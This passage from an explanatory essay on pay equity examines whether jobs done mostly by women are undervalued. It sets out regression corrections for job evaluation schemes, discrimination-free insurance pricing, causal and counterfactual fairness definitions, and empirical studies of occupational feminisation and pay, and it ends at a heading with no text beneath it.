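This correction cuts some workers' pay, including the roads engineer's, which drops from EUR 40,000 to EUR 35,000. If the council raised pay for the underpaid jobs without cutting anyone else's, its wage bill would increase by 3.6 per cent. The committee warned that some workers might see a correction as replacing old inequities with new ones, and that avoiding this could take a substantial increase in the wage bill.

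Employers can also adjust each job's current pay to offset the effect of its sex composition, without adopting the formula. At the council, the adjustment would be EUR 10,000 × (F − 0.5), which adds EUR 5,000 to a nursery assistant's pay and subtracts EUR 5,000 from a roads engineer's. The results match the corrected scheme because nothing else affects the council's pay. Elsewhere, this method would preserve other pay differences between jobs, such as extra pay for a skill that is hard to recruit locally, as long as they were unrelated to sex composition.

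The committee also proposed fitting the weights only to jobs done mostly by white men, assuming these men face no discrimination, and then applying the weights to everyone. This avoids having to decide which demands deserve pay, because the weights come from market pay in jobs where nobody suspects bias. Leaving race aside, the council has four mostly male jobs. Fitting the scheme to those four gives a weight of 13 for budget responsibility and 7 for care, which removes only part of the bias, because the four jobs still differ in their share of women. None of them involves care without a budget, so the weight on care depends entirely on one job, the youth centre manager's. The committee acknowledged that men's jobs may differ too much from women's to provide good weights for them.

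In 1981, employers had hardly tried any of these corrections, and the committee did not recommend any of them without reservation.

### The same idea in later work

Researchers who study prices and eligibility rules have since proposed the same correction for models that assess individuals. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) considered models that may not use race, gender or age but use correlated variables, such as postcodes and credit scores. They tested their method on data from an American system that profiles unemployed workers. Compared with banning the contentious variables, it removed their proxy effects while maintaining predictive accuracy.

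Banning factors associated with one sex works badly. If the council's consultant dropped budget responsibility because it is associated with men, the weight on care would stay at 6, so the scheme would still undervalue care. A care home manager would also earn no more than a nursery assistant, and the scheme would explain only 15 per cent of the variation in current pay. Budget responsibility is a real job demand, and the only problem is the extra weight it gained from sex composition.

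The fullest mathematical treatment of this problem comes from insurance. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) begins with a made-up health insurer whose customers are smokers and non-smokers. Women make up 85 per cent of the smokers and 30 per cent of the non-smokers. The table shows the rate of claims in each group.

| | Women | Men | Sex ignored | Sex averaged out |
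|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

An insurer that ignores sex divides all the smokers' claims by the number of smokers and gets 0.229. This is the same as averaging the women's and men's rates with weights of 85 and 15 per cent:

rate ignoring sex = women's rate × P(woman, given smoker) + men's rate × P(man, given smoker)

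The insurer has therefore used smoking to infer sex, although it never recorded anyone's sex in the calculation. Lindholm and colleagues replace the two probabilities with the shares of women and men among all customers, 45 and 55 per cent, and use these same shares for smokers and non-smokers:

corrected rate = women's rate × P(woman) + men's rate × P(man)

The difference between smokers and non-smokers then shrinks from 0.053 to 0.016. About 70 per cent of what seemed to be the cost of smoking came from the higher claims of women, who happened to smoke more. The committee did the same thing when it gave every job the average share of women. The insurer averages over the sex of individual customers and the committee averages over the share of women in each job, but the arithmetic is identical in a simple additive formula like the council's.

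The insurance version applies to any statistical model, and Lindholm and colleagues demonstrate it on a neural network. But in more complex models, the corrected prices may not add up to the right total. In the smoking example, the corrected rates would cover 110.77 claims when customers made 112. The insurer can fix this by using a slightly different share of women, 48.3 per cent, in the averaging. The council did not have this problem because the effects of its factors and of F add up.

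This problem also occurs in real data. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) reports that the same researchers examined a motor insurance portfolio and found that standard models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no influence on prices.

The correction works the same way for both sexes. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the correction would lower men's prices instead if the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped in their example, and that it is not meant to make up for past injustice. Likewise, if an employer paid more for jobs because women did them, the committee's formula would reduce those jobs' pay.

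### When leaving sex out is enough

Blinding sometimes works without any correction. In the derivation, the bias in each weight is c times the factor's association with F, so it disappears if sex composition has no effect on pay (c is zero) or if the factors are unrelated to sex composition (d1 and d2 are zero). Lindholm and colleagues reach the second result for insurance, where ignoring sex and averaging it out give identical prices if customers' other characteristics are independent of sex.

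Suppose every pair had one job with 60 per cent women and one with 40 per cent, and the council still penalised jobs for having more women. In both the budget-only pair and the care-only pair, the job with more women would currently pay EUR 34,000 and the other EUR 36,000. A scheme fitted without F would give both demands a weight of 10 and pay all four jobs EUR 35,000, so blinding would remove the whole penalty.

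An employer can check this condition by trying to predict each job's share of women from its factor scores. At the original council, the scores predict it to within 10 percentage points, so blinding is unsafe. Many real employers would probably get a similar result, because the share of women differs so much between care work and technical work.

### Where the correction fails

The correction depends on jobs that make the same demands but differ in sex composition. Without the plus and minus 0.1 in the council data, the two jobs in each pair would have identical scores, shares of women and pay. Several explanations would then fit the data equally well. In one, there is no penalty for women's jobs, and the council values budget responsibility at 14 and care at 6. In another, the penalty is EUR 10,000 and both demands are worth 10. In a third, the penalty is EUR 20,000, budget responsibility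 is worth 6 and care is worth 14. No statistical method could distinguish between them, because each predicts every salary exactly.

Lindholm and colleagues give a similar example, in which the qualifications an insurer records include a degree from a women's college. No man has one, so nobody can estimate what a man with that degree would cost the insurer. The insurer can drop the education data, or it can assume that the difference in cost between the sexes is the same whatever college people attended, but it can't test that assumption without men who have the degree.

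Even when the correction is possible, a little noise in pay can change the corrected weights substantially. The council's pairs differ by only 20 percentage points in their share of women and by EUR 2,000 in pay. If something unrelated added EUR 1,000 to the job with more women in every pair, the estimated penalty would halve to EUR 5,000, and the corrected weights would be 12 and 8. The correction also requires enough jobs. An employer who wanted to fit weights for all fourteen subfactors in the scheme published by the European Commission and EIGE, along with a starting amount and a weight for F, would need at least sixteen jobs, and in practice many more, while the company in the earlier sections has only two jobs.

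Leaving out a legitimate factor can make a regression show a penalty where there is none. Suppose the stores clerk, roads engineer, home carer and youth centre manager have to be on call in the evenings and the other four don't. The council ignores sex composition and pays EUR 2,000 for being on call, EUR 14,000 for budget responsibility and EUR 6,000 for care. Every salary in the table stays the same. If the consultant doesn't score jobs for being on call, the regression will still show a penalty of EUR 10,000 for all-women jobs, and the correction will change both weights to 10. The apparent penalty is five times the on-call payment because the shares of women in each pair differ by only 20 percentage points.

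The committee anticipated this objection and used training in mathematics as its example. It replied that a scheme's designer should have to identify and include every legitimate factor, and shouldn't be able to dismiss the penalty by saying that some unmeasured factor might explain it. This is a reasonable rule about who has to produce the evidence, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. Schwab objected that, under reasonable assumptions about employers' practices, the committee's procedures would find discrimination against women's jobs when there was none. He suggested choosing the benchmark jobs and firms more carefully so that the wages were unbiased from the start. That avoids the regression problem, but it requires knowing beforehand which wages are unbiased.

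The committee also suggested adding the average experience of the workers in each job, since men tend to have more experience and employers normally pay for it. This might make the estimated penalty more accurate, but it would bring facts about the workers back into a procedure that is supposed to value only the job.

Unreliable scores also distort the estimate. If they give care too little weight, F picks up some of care's value, because women's jobs involve more care, and the penalty looks smaller than it is. Unreliable scores for budget responsibility have the opposite effect. Cain found that ratings for work with people were less reliable in service jobs than in manufacturing, which suggests that understatement is a real risk for care work.

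The correction requires data on sex. An employer needs only the share of women in each job, which it can calculate from its payroll. Insurers, however, need the protected characteristics of individual customers, and Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them could conflict with privacy. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the case in which insurers have only a privatised version of those characteristics, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to handle several protected characteristics at once.

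A firm that sells a role-only salary tool, and collects no data on sex to prove the tool is neutral, cannot check its weights in this way or correct them. It could collect the data, use it while fitting the weights, and then delete it.

### What influences the people who score jobs

People score jobs on each factor, and the committee expected them to undervalue women's jobs. It relied on experiments in which people rated the same performance lower when they believed it was a woman's. Those experiments tested ratings of workers, and the committee acknowledged that there was almost no evidence about ratings of jobs. Most later studies of job ratings did not find the direct bias the committee had expected.

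*The Effects of Market Survey Rates, Job Evaluation and Job Gender* (Rynes, Weber and Milkovich, 1988) summarises two experiments. Schwab and Grams (1985) asked 103 pay professionals to rate a job from a description that stated how many women and how many men held it. Changing the proportions had no effect on the ratings. Grams and Schwab (1985) got similar results with students, except that the proportions seemed to affect their ratings of the job's complexity. But in both studies, telling raters the current market wage substantially affected the points they awarded.

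Grams and Schwab called this indirect bias. Like the halo effect that Hyman described, it lets raters with no prejudice against women's jobs carry existing underpayment into the scores. Lengnick-Hall reproduced the effect in *The effects of group process on reducing bias in job evaluation* and called it salary-level bias. McArthur attributed such errors to the limits of human attention and memory in a paper on comparing the worth of jobs. People notice and recall information that fits what they already believe, even when they don't mean to distort anything.

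Training does not seem to remove the effect. In *Investigation of Bias in Job Evaluation Ratings of Comparable Worth Study Participants*, Mount and Ellis (1987) tested 53 evaluators at the University of Iowa, each with 20 hours of training and more than 100 hours of experience evaluating jobs. The evaluators still gave higher ratings to jobs that the researchers had labelled with higher pay, though the effect was smaller than in other studies. They also slightly favoured women's jobs, but this result did not reach the usual standard for statistical significance. Rynes and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' training in pay discrimination may have led them to overcompensate.

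Rynes and colleagues then ran their own, larger experiment, in which they asked 406 pay administrators to set new rates for nine jobs. Half the questionnaires described jobs that mostly women do, such as secretary and nurse, and half described jobs that mostly men do, such as security guard and electrician. The researchers paired jobs from the two sets that had the same current pay, market rate and evaluation points, then varied the market rates and points by up to 6 per cent in either direction. Whether the jobs were women's or men's made no overall difference to the new rates. The market rate had a much stronger effect (effect size 0.59) than the evaluation points (0.15).

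This is good evidence that pay administrators do not routinely mark a job down because women do it, but it doesn't show that the rates they worked from were fair. The researchers matched women's and men's jobs that already had similar pay, so any bias in that pay was the same for every participant and could not show up in the results. The researchers also had trouble finding men's jobs that paid as little as the lowest-paid women's jobs.

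Job titles may still matter. McShane (1990), in *Two tests of direct gender bias in job evaluation ratings*, asked 168 business students to rate five jobs. They rated the same description lower when it had a title associated with women, but the stated share of women in the job made no difference. The trained evaluators in Iowa did not penalise such titles, so the effect may be limited to inexperienced raters. The committee had suggested leaving titles off descriptions, which would be an easy precaution in any case.

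Indirect bias also weakens the committee's correction. Suppose the council's raters know what each job pays and add 0.2 to its score on each factor for every EUR 10,000 of pay. The inflated scores contain part of the penalty for women's jobs, so a regression that includes F will estimate the penalty at about EUR 7,100 instead of EUR 10,000. The corrected scheme will pay the two budget-only jobs about EUR 36,100 on average and the two care-only jobs about EUR 33,900, which leaves more than a quarter of the original EUR 8,000 difference. Employers can reduce this by not telling raters what the jobs pay, but that is hard when the raters work there.

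Different forms of job evaluation also tend to rank jobs quite differently, as Schwab noted. Arnault, Gordon and colleagues (2001), in *An Experimental Study of Job Evaluation and Comparable Worth*, had three commercial firms rate the same 27 jobs at a real company and found that the firms based their ratings on different traits. The researchers concluded that at least one firm had failed to measure the jobs' inherent worth accurately. If jobs have no inherent worth, as the committee thought, the firms may have valued different things. In that case, a company that hires one of them is also choosing what to reward, and may not realise this unless it asks a second firm to rate the same jobs.

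## Whether lower pay for women's jobs is undervaluation

The example assumed that the invented council paid women's jobs EUR 10,000 a year less. If real employers pay women's jobs less for reasons that have nothing to do with sex, a scheme fitted to their pay inherits no bias. Pay-equity researchers argue that jobs done mostly by women pay less than jobs done mostly by men, even after allowing for the jobs' demands and the workers' qualifications, and conclude that the sex of the workforce lowers the pay. Few people dispute that women's jobs pay less, but economists and sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how much of the difference remains in a fair comparison, and whether the remainder is undervaluation, meaning lower pay for a job because women do it.

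### What the remaining difference looks like

Liepmann and Hegewisch (2026), in *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work*, calculated that 47 per cent of American women would have had to change occupation in 2024 for women to have the same share of every occupation, down from 67 per cent in 1972. They then used 573,030 survey records from 2015 to 2024 to compare yearly wages with the share of women in each worker's occupation, allowing for education, age, hours, race, region and the worker's own sex. Someone in an occupation with 75 per cent women earned about 11 per cent less than a similar person in one with 25 per cent. This difference has barely changed since the mid-1980s.

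Men in women's occupations lost almost as much pay as women did, so the difference can't simply come from employers paying women less than the men they work beside. Liepmann and Hegewisch measured that gap separately, at about 12 per cent. But they controlled only for what workers bring to a job, not for what the job demands. Two occupations with equally educated workers can differ in danger, responsibility or training, and part of the 11 per cent difference may be ordinary pay for those things.

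England, Herbert and colleagues (1994) studied occupations from the 1980 US census in *The Gendered Valuation of Occupations and Skills*. Even after allowing for skill, they found that a higher share of women in an occupation lowered the pay of both men and women. They also had students rank occupations by how much the work involved helping people, encouraging their development or looking after them. Occupations that ranked higher paid less. A job evaluator would expect such a demand to raise a job's pay or leave it unchanged, but here it seemed to lower it.

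Low pay for care and low pay for women's work may have different causes, though. In 2002 Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre estimated that caring occupations paid 5 to 6 per cent less than comparable ones, but nurses, most of whom are women, earned more than comparable workers. Liepmann and Hegewisch compared care services with business services such as finance and law, where education levels are similar. In business services, occupations that required one standard deviation more social skill paid 5.8 per cent more. In care, the difference was 2.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. One explanation they give is that care is partly a public good. A good nursery benefits future employers and neighbours who never pay its fees, so it can't turn that benefit into wages for its staff. That would hold down nursery assistants' pay even if most of them were men.

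### Which comes first, the women or the low pay

A survey from one period cannot show whether a job's pay falls because women do it or women end up in jobs that already pay badly. Sociologists call the first idea devaluation and the second queuing. In the queuing account, everyone wants the well-paid jobs and employers prefer men, so men fill the best jobs and women get the rest. Both accounts involve discrimination, but they have different implications for a job evaluation scheme. If queuing is the full explanation, employers discriminate when they hire, and the low pay of women's jobs has some other cause.

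Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, tried to separate the two using the six US censuses from 1950 to 2000. They divided the workforce into 653 combinations of occupation and industry and compared each one with its own long-run average. This removes the effect of every permanent feature of the work, measured or not, such as the danger of mining. They calculated men's and women's median pay separately, because a combined figure would fall whenever women joined an occupation that paid them less than men.

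When the share of women in an occupation rose, its relative pay tended to be lower ten years later. Occupations that were at least two-thirds female generally paid 6 to 10 per cent less than mixed ones a decade later. Earlier pay rarely predicted the later share of women. The main exception was the 1950s, when women tended to enter occupations whose pay was already falling.

This method doesn't remove the effects of job features that change over time. If typewriters and then computers made an office job simpler while men were leaving it, its pay could fall for a reason unrelated to sex. No source re-rated every occupation's skill demands each decade, so Levanon and colleagues used workers' education and experience as stand-ins. They also acknowledged that employers may have simplified jobs because women were entering them and then cut the pay, which their method would count as devaluation.

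An earlier study by England, Allison and Wu (2007) covered only 19 years and found the effect mainly when it allowed eight or nine years for pay to respond. They suggested that employers might have undervalued women's jobs when the occupations were new and then left the pay scales largely alone. As an example of such inertia, Levanon and colleagues cite Marlene Kim's finding that a job's 1931 pay in California's civil service still helped to predict its 1993 pay, even after she allowed for what the same work paid outside the civil service. This shows how long a pay decision can last, though it does not prove sex bias. A scheme fitted to the state's 1993 pay would have partly reflected decisions made in 1931, whether or not anyone was still undervaluing women's jobs.

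### Natural experiments

Economists prefer to study changes in an occupation's share of women that have nothing to do with the occupation itself. *Do Wages Fall When Women Enter an Occupation?* (Harris, 2022) uses the growth in American women's education and employment between 1960 and 2010. In an occupation that hired only people with postgraduate degrees, the growth in women's education alone would have raised the share of women from 15 to 59 per cent if male and female postgraduates were equally likely to choose it. The share would have risen from about 80 to 97 per cent if women were 20 times as likely as men to choose it, and from under 1 to 7 per cent if men were 20 times as likely as women. Harris predicted the increase for real occupations from the choices men and women made in 1980, then compared pay in occupations with large predicted increases, such as psychology, and small ones,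 such as physics and nursing.

A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of women lowered men's average pay by about 8 per cent and women's by 7 per cent in the same census year. The published version of the paper reports falls of 9 per cent for men and 14 per cent for women over the following ten years, and an earlier draft reports falls of 4.5 and 8.6 per cent after twenty years. An influx of educated women might also lower pay simply by adding workers, but the effect remained after Harris allowed for the extra labour each occupation could expect.

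The estimate is doubtful partly because it is so large. If each 10-point rise lowered men's pay by 8 per cent, a 50-point rise would lower it by about a third, several times the difference that Liepmann and Hegewisch observed. In the same data, Harris found little or no relationship between pay and the actual share of women, so the result depends on using predicted shares. Harris attributes the difference between the two results to sampling error and to educated women moving into growing occupations, which would hide the penalty. Most of the occupations behind the result also have highly educated workers and a fairly even mix of men and women, so it may not apply to care assistants.

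German reunification was a separate natural experiment. East German women were more likely to work than West German women and chose different occupations, so reunification suddenly increased the supply of female workers in some West German occupations but not others. *Does the Gender Composition of an Occupation Affect Wages?* reports that a higher share of women lowered pay there too, which makes it less likely that the American result is an artifact of US census data.

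Neither experiment by itself establishes undervaluation, because the work can change along with the workforce. Harris reports that as women came to make up about 80 per cent of new veterinary graduates in the United States, practices increasingly sent emergencies to regional hospitals instead of keeping their own staff on call. A vet who is no longer on call at night has a less demanding job, and a job evaluation scheme could fairly give it fewer points. Harris also found weak evidence for the other explanation, that outsiders think less of an occupation once more women do it. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of women went with a fall of 1.6 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale of occupational prestige.

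### Training

Tony Tam (1997), in *Sex Segregation and Occupational Gender Inequality in the United States*, attributed the whole pay penalty in women's jobs to specialised training. Workers will spend years learning a skill that is useful in only one line of work if it later earns them enough extra pay. A woman who expects to stop work for some years to raise children has less time to earn that extra pay, so she may choose an occupation that requires less specialised training. When Tam allowed for the length of specialised training in each occupation and industry, along with a few facts about the workers, the share of women in an occupation made no difference to pay.

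England, Joan Hermsen and David Cotter answered in *The Devaluation of Women's Work* (2000) that Tam had left out the general education each occupation requires. Suppose a librarian and a lift engineer both need two years of specialised training and earn the same, but the librarian also needs a degree. Counting only specialised training shows no penalty, even though the librarian earns less than her education would normally bring. When the three sociologists added general education, the penalty for women's occupations came back. Tam replied that errors in measuring what occupations require could have produced that result.

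Later evidence mostly favours England's side. The British study *Occupational sex-segregation, specialized human capital and wages (2013)* found that women's occupations paid less even after allowing for specialised skills and unmeasured differences between workers. *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction* reports that the raw link between the share of women and pay in the United States weakened from 1960 and was no longer statistically significant by 2015. After allowing for education, however, the link grew stronger. Women had moved into occupations that require a lot of education and pay well for it, which weakened the raw link.

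Researchers have usually taken their measures of job demands from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose raters placed nursery school teachers below a dog pound attendant. If the ratings understate what women's jobs demand, a study that controls for them will treat some underpayment as fair, and it can find no penalty because the same bias affects both the pay and the ratings. Cain's criticisms concerned the complexity ratings, and the training time ratings may be sounder, so the size of this error is unknown.

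### Working conditions and hours

Employers often have to pay extra, called a compensating differential, for work that is dangerous, dirty or lonely. Since more men do such work, Randall Filer argued that these payments could explain the lower pay in women's jobs. In *Occupational Segregation, Compensating Differentials, and Comparable Worth* (1989), he controlled for more than 200 features of about 430 occupations, covering effort, responsibility and working conditions, and found that an occupation's share of women had no significant effect on its pay.

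His result is hard to interpret because it rests on so many features and so few occupations. At the council, the penalty could be estimated only because jobs with the same demands had different shares of women. If 200 features together predict an occupation's share of women almost exactly, very little variation remains from which to estimate a penalty, and a real one may not be statistically significant.

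Jerry Jacobs and Ronnie Steinberg tested the theory in *Compensating Differentials and the Male-Female Wage Gap* (1990), using data from the New York State study described earlier. They found that men's jobs were unpleasant in different ways from women's but not more unpleasant overall, and that unpleasant conditions generally did not raise pay. The theory probably does explain some of the pay of oil-rig workers and high-voltage electricians, but it is a poor explanation for why a state would pay a clerk who deals with violent clients no more than one who does not.

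Flexible hours are a more plausible explanation for the lower pay. Many women accept lower pay for a job that lets them collect a child from school, and few data sets record flexibility well. But women's jobs are not always flexible. A nursery assistant cannot leave twelve toddlers at noon to see a doctor, and care homes need staff on Christmas night. In the Harris draft, average weekly hours fell as the share of women rose, but this fall was not statistically significant after allowing for labour supply.

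Workers in women's jobs might also be less productive in ways that surveys don't measure. Researchers can check this by following the same people as they change occupations. David Macpherson and Barry Hirsch did this in 1995 and found that people earned less in occupations with more women, though training requirements, hazards and other measured features of the jobs explained most of the loss. Harris objects that people who switch were close to indifferent between the two occupations. If pay falls for everyone in an occupation, those with good alternatives leave, and those without stay and lose money. Comparing the pay of people who switch would miss that loss. The objection is sound, but it only weakens the evidence against a general penalty and doesn't show that one exists.

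### The market as an explanation

Someone can accept that women's jobs pay less than equally demanding men's jobs and still deny that they are undervalued. On this view, pay is whatever it takes to get enough people to do the work, and a job's demands affect pay only by making workers scarcer or more useful. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, takes this position in *As women enter an occupation, average pay falls*. It observes that women more often say they want work that is satisfying in itself, such as helping people, while men care more about money. If so, many people compete for satisfying jobs, and employers can fill them for less.

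The council's corrected scheme pays nursery assistants and roads engineers EUR 35,000 each, instead of EUR 30,000 and EUR 40,000. On the same view, if the old salaries were the market rates, the council will have more applicants for nursery work than it can hire, and its engineers will leave for private firms. It may also close nurseries that it can no longer afford.

The economist Barbara Bergmann explained the same pay differently. If employers keep women out of many occupations, women crowd into the others and push down pay there. On this account, the council really can hire nursery workers at the market rate of EUR 30,000, but that rate is low because other employers turned women away. Johnson and Solon (1984), in *Pay Differences Between Women's and Men's Jobs*, thought that the better remedy for crowding was to enforce the law against discrimination in hiring. They conceded that this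 would do little for older women who had already spent their careers in typing pools. Crowding affects a system that learns from pay in the same way as prejudice about the work itself, because both lower the pay in its data.

Employers also have some choice over what they pay. A town's only hospital may be able to keep nurses' pay below what competing hospitals would offer, because nurses who want better pay would have to move. Raising pay there would fill vacancies instead of creating a queue of applicants. Johnson and Solon saw little evidence that this applied to enough women's jobs to explain the general pattern. More commonly, any salary within a range would fill a post, and where the pay falls in that range depends on the employer's customs. The civil service pay that Kim traced back to 1931 fits that description.

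### What happened when employers changed the pay

Several governments have tested the prediction about shortages and surpluses by adopting comparable worth, the American name for equal pay for different jobs of equal value. Minnesota passed such a law for its state employees in 1982 and raised pay in women's jobs over about four years, at a cost of 3.7 per cent of the payroll, without cutting men's pay to fund the raises. Mark Killingsworth (1990), in *The Economics of Comparable Worth*, found that the policy raised the relative pay of women's jobs and reduced employment in them somewhat. June O'Neill and two colleagues found in 1989 that the jobs that received raises in Washington State became a smaller share of state employment.

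Australia's national wage tribunals had set lower minimum rates for women, and decisions in 1969 and 1972 raised those rates by roughly 30 per cent relative to men's within a few years. Robert Gregory and Ronald Duncan (1981) found that women's employment continued to grow faster than men's, though more slowly than it would have without the raises.

Ontario extended comparable worth to private employers in the early 1990s. Michael Baker and Nicole Fortin, in *Comparable Worth in a Decentralized Labour Market* (2004), found that many smaller firms did not comply and that the law had little effect on the pay of women's jobs overall. Part of the difficulty was that many small firms had no men's jobs to compare with the women's jobs.

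In these cases, raising pay reduced jobs or job growth somewhat, but caused nothing like the collapse that the strongest version of the market argument implies. But three of the four examples involved governments or wage tribunals, and a state cannot move its clerical work abroad or go bankrupt as easily as a firm can. The results are also better evidence of how raising pay affects employment than of whether the old pay was biased. Employers who need about the same number of nurses at any reasonable salary will keep most of them after a raise, whether or not the old salary was fair.

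### Who has to explain the difference

The National Academies' committee wanted a scheme's designer to have to name any unmeasured demand that might explain the penalty. But its report acknowledges that treating an unexplained difference as discrimination requires two strong assumptions, that researchers have measured every relevant factor and that they have measured each one without error. It says these assumptions almost never hold completely. It also says that a missing factor can explain the difference only if it differs between women and men, affects pay, and doesn't largely repeat a factor already in the analysis. Education, for example, can't explain a difference that remains among equally educated people, and a demand that is equally common in women's and men's jobs can't explain it either.

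The committee's rule suits a single employer, which knows its jobs, chose the factors, and can find out whether its roads engineers are on call at night. Employees usually can't find this out. An employer that can't name a job demand that would explain the difference in pay has little ground for insisting that one exists. Under the rule, however, some employers will have a legitimate reason that they can't document and will raise pay that was already fair.

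The rule works less well for finding out what is true of an economy, because nobody holds the missing records and a researcher's failure to think of a factor is weak evidence that none exists. Economists, for example, considered flexible hours important long before they could measure them.

### How large the effect is likely to be

Johnson and Solon asked how much the overall pay gap would shrink if the penalty disappeared. They used a 1978 survey of 24,056 men and 19,412 women, and adjusted for the workers' characteristics, industry, union membership and the demands of their occupations. After these adjustments, women earned 9 per cent less in an all-female occupation than in an all-male one, and men earned 15 per cent less. Without the adjustments, the differences were 22 per cent for women and 29 per cent for men.

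On average, women worked in occupations that were 71 per cent female, and men in occupations that were 21 per cent female. In logarithms, where small differences are close to percentages, removing the penalty would have raised women's average pay by 0.090 × 0.71, or 0.064, and men's by 0.168 × 0.21, or 0.035. The pay gap would have narrowed by 0.029, from 0.411 to 0.382, or only about 7 per cent. Women would have earned 31.8 per cent less than men instead of 33.7 per cent less.

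Much of the drop from the raw figures comes from accounting for industry, since construction and heavy manufacturing paid well and employed mostly men. Johnson and Solon had a good reason to set industry differences aside, because comparable-worth laws apply within a firm and cannot make a nursery match a car factory's pay. That reason doesn't apply to software that learns from pay across the whole economy, which can also learn the pay difference between the nursery and the factory.

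To make the estimates easier to compare, the table converts them into the pay shortfall in an occupation that is 75 per cent women compared with one that is 25 per cent women.

| Source | US data from | What the estimate allows for | Shortfall for men | Shortfall for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Solon | 1978 | Nothing | 16% | 11% |
| Johnson and Solon | 1978 | Worker, industry, union and job demands | 8% | 4% |
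| Levanon and colleagues | 1950–2000 | Permanent features of the work, earlier pay, education and experience | 2–6% | 3–5% |
| Liepmann and Hegewisch | 2015–2024 | Education, age, hours, race and region | 11% | 12% |

The range for Levanon and colleagues reflects different ways of classifying occupations, and is based on the assumption that pay falls smoothly as the share of women rises. They found the larger figure of 6 to 10 per cent when they compared mostly female with mixed occupations. The recent estimate probably overstates undervaluation because it doesn't account for job demands or industry. The 1978 estimate with full allowances may understate it because its measures of job demands may themselves undervalue women's work.

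A shortfall of roughly 4 to 11 per cent is therefore a fair summary for occupations this far apart. Some of it is probably undervaluation, since men in these occupations lose pay too and pay tends to fall after women arrive. Some of it may be lower pay in exchange for flexible hours or other things nobody has measured well. The evidence doesn't allow a confident estimate of how much each contributes.

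The council cut the pay of a job with one demand from EUR 40,000 if only men did it to EUR 30,000 if only women did, a penalty of 25 per cent. Both estimates imply a smaller penalty. The one for women from 1978, with full allowances, implies about 9 per cent, or EUR 3,400, and the one for all workers from 2015 to 2024 implies about 21 per cent, or EUR 8,600. The council paid EUR 10,000 each for budget responsibility and care. If its penalty had been EUR 3,400, a scheme fitted to its pay would value budget responsibility at EUR 11,400 and care at EUR 8,600. If the penalty had been EUR 8,600, the values would be EUR 13,400 and EUR 6,600.

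## Whether a job category can be separated from gender

Every estimate of a penalty for women's jobs compares jobs that make the same demands but have different shares of women. The comparison assumes that a job's demands can be separated from the sex of its workforce. That assumption seems safe for book-keeping but is less safe for calming frightened residents, because many people think of care as women's work whoever does it.

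A grade or skill rating that correlates with sex might be a proxy for sex, a legitimate reason for higher or lower pay, or part of what people mean by gender. A designer should stop a proxy from influencing pay and can leave a legitimate reason alone. If nurturing is part of what makes a job women's work, the right choice is much less obvious.

### Proxies and resolving variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a causal graph to separate proxies from legitimate reasons. An arrow in the graph means that one variable influences another. One example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and the gap disappeared within departments. In the graph for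 this example, the arrows run from sex to department choice and from department choice to admission.

A *resolving variable* is one that sex influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from sex to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is a resolving variable and sex affects Berkeley's admissions decisions only through it, those decisions show no unresolved discrimination.

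A *proxy* is a variable that sex influences and that we think should not affect the decision, such as a first name. A system shows no proxy discrimination if changing the proxy by hand never changes the results:

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

Here R is the system's output, P is the proxy, and do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p regardless of what would normally determine it.

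Deleting the proxy from the inputs does not always achieve this. The experiment with business students suggests that a job title associated with women could lower the job's complexity score. Suppose it lowers the score by 5 points, and each point adds EUR 10 to monthly pay. A pay system that receives the score but not the title would still pay EUR 50 less for the same job under that title. To cancel the effect, the system has to use the title and add the EUR 50 back. Deleting the title is enough if it doesn't affect any of the other inputs.

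Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that people decide which variables count as resolving and which as proxies. Nothing in the graph marks department choice as acceptable. A sceptic distrusts every path from sex unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone with a more benevolent view allows every path unless it runs through a proxy. The researchers also prove that, even after people agree on the resolving variables, no test based only on observed data can in general determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Different graphs can produce the same data, just as bias or a shortage of technicians could have produced the same payroll at the invented company.

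### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid the labels by comparing the actual world with an imagined one. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its output for a person would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to the other group:

Pr(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute (here, sex), X is what we observe about the person, and Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction she would have received had her sex been a′. In that case, everything sex influences also changes, and everything else about her stays the same. The simplest way to meet the condition is to use only variables that sex does not influence, directly or indirectly.

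"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which people of a certain race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars. An insurer that looks only at the car's colour overcharges members of that race, so ignoring race creates unfairness. In a linear model, a regression on both race and colour removes the unfairness. The National Academies' committee took the same approach when it included the share of women in the regression for factor weights.

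Counterfactual fairness demands more than the argument that a role-only system is neutral because changing an employee's sex changes none of its inputs. It also takes into account that the employee's job may change. In the invented company, the 95 women earn EUR 3,198 a month on average and the 105 men earn EUR 3,553. If sex influenced which jobs people took, some of the women would have been technicians had they been men, and the system would have given them technicians' pay. The system may therefore not be counterfactually fair to the people it pays, even though it never sees their sex.

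The company could reasonably reply that it did not decide who trained as a technician. In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, it would be calling the job a resolving variable. That is a good defence only if the pay difference between the two jobs is itself acceptable, so the definitions have to be applied to jobs as well as people. For jobs, the protected attribute is the share of women, and the features to classify are the job's demands and grade.

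### A lifting requirement

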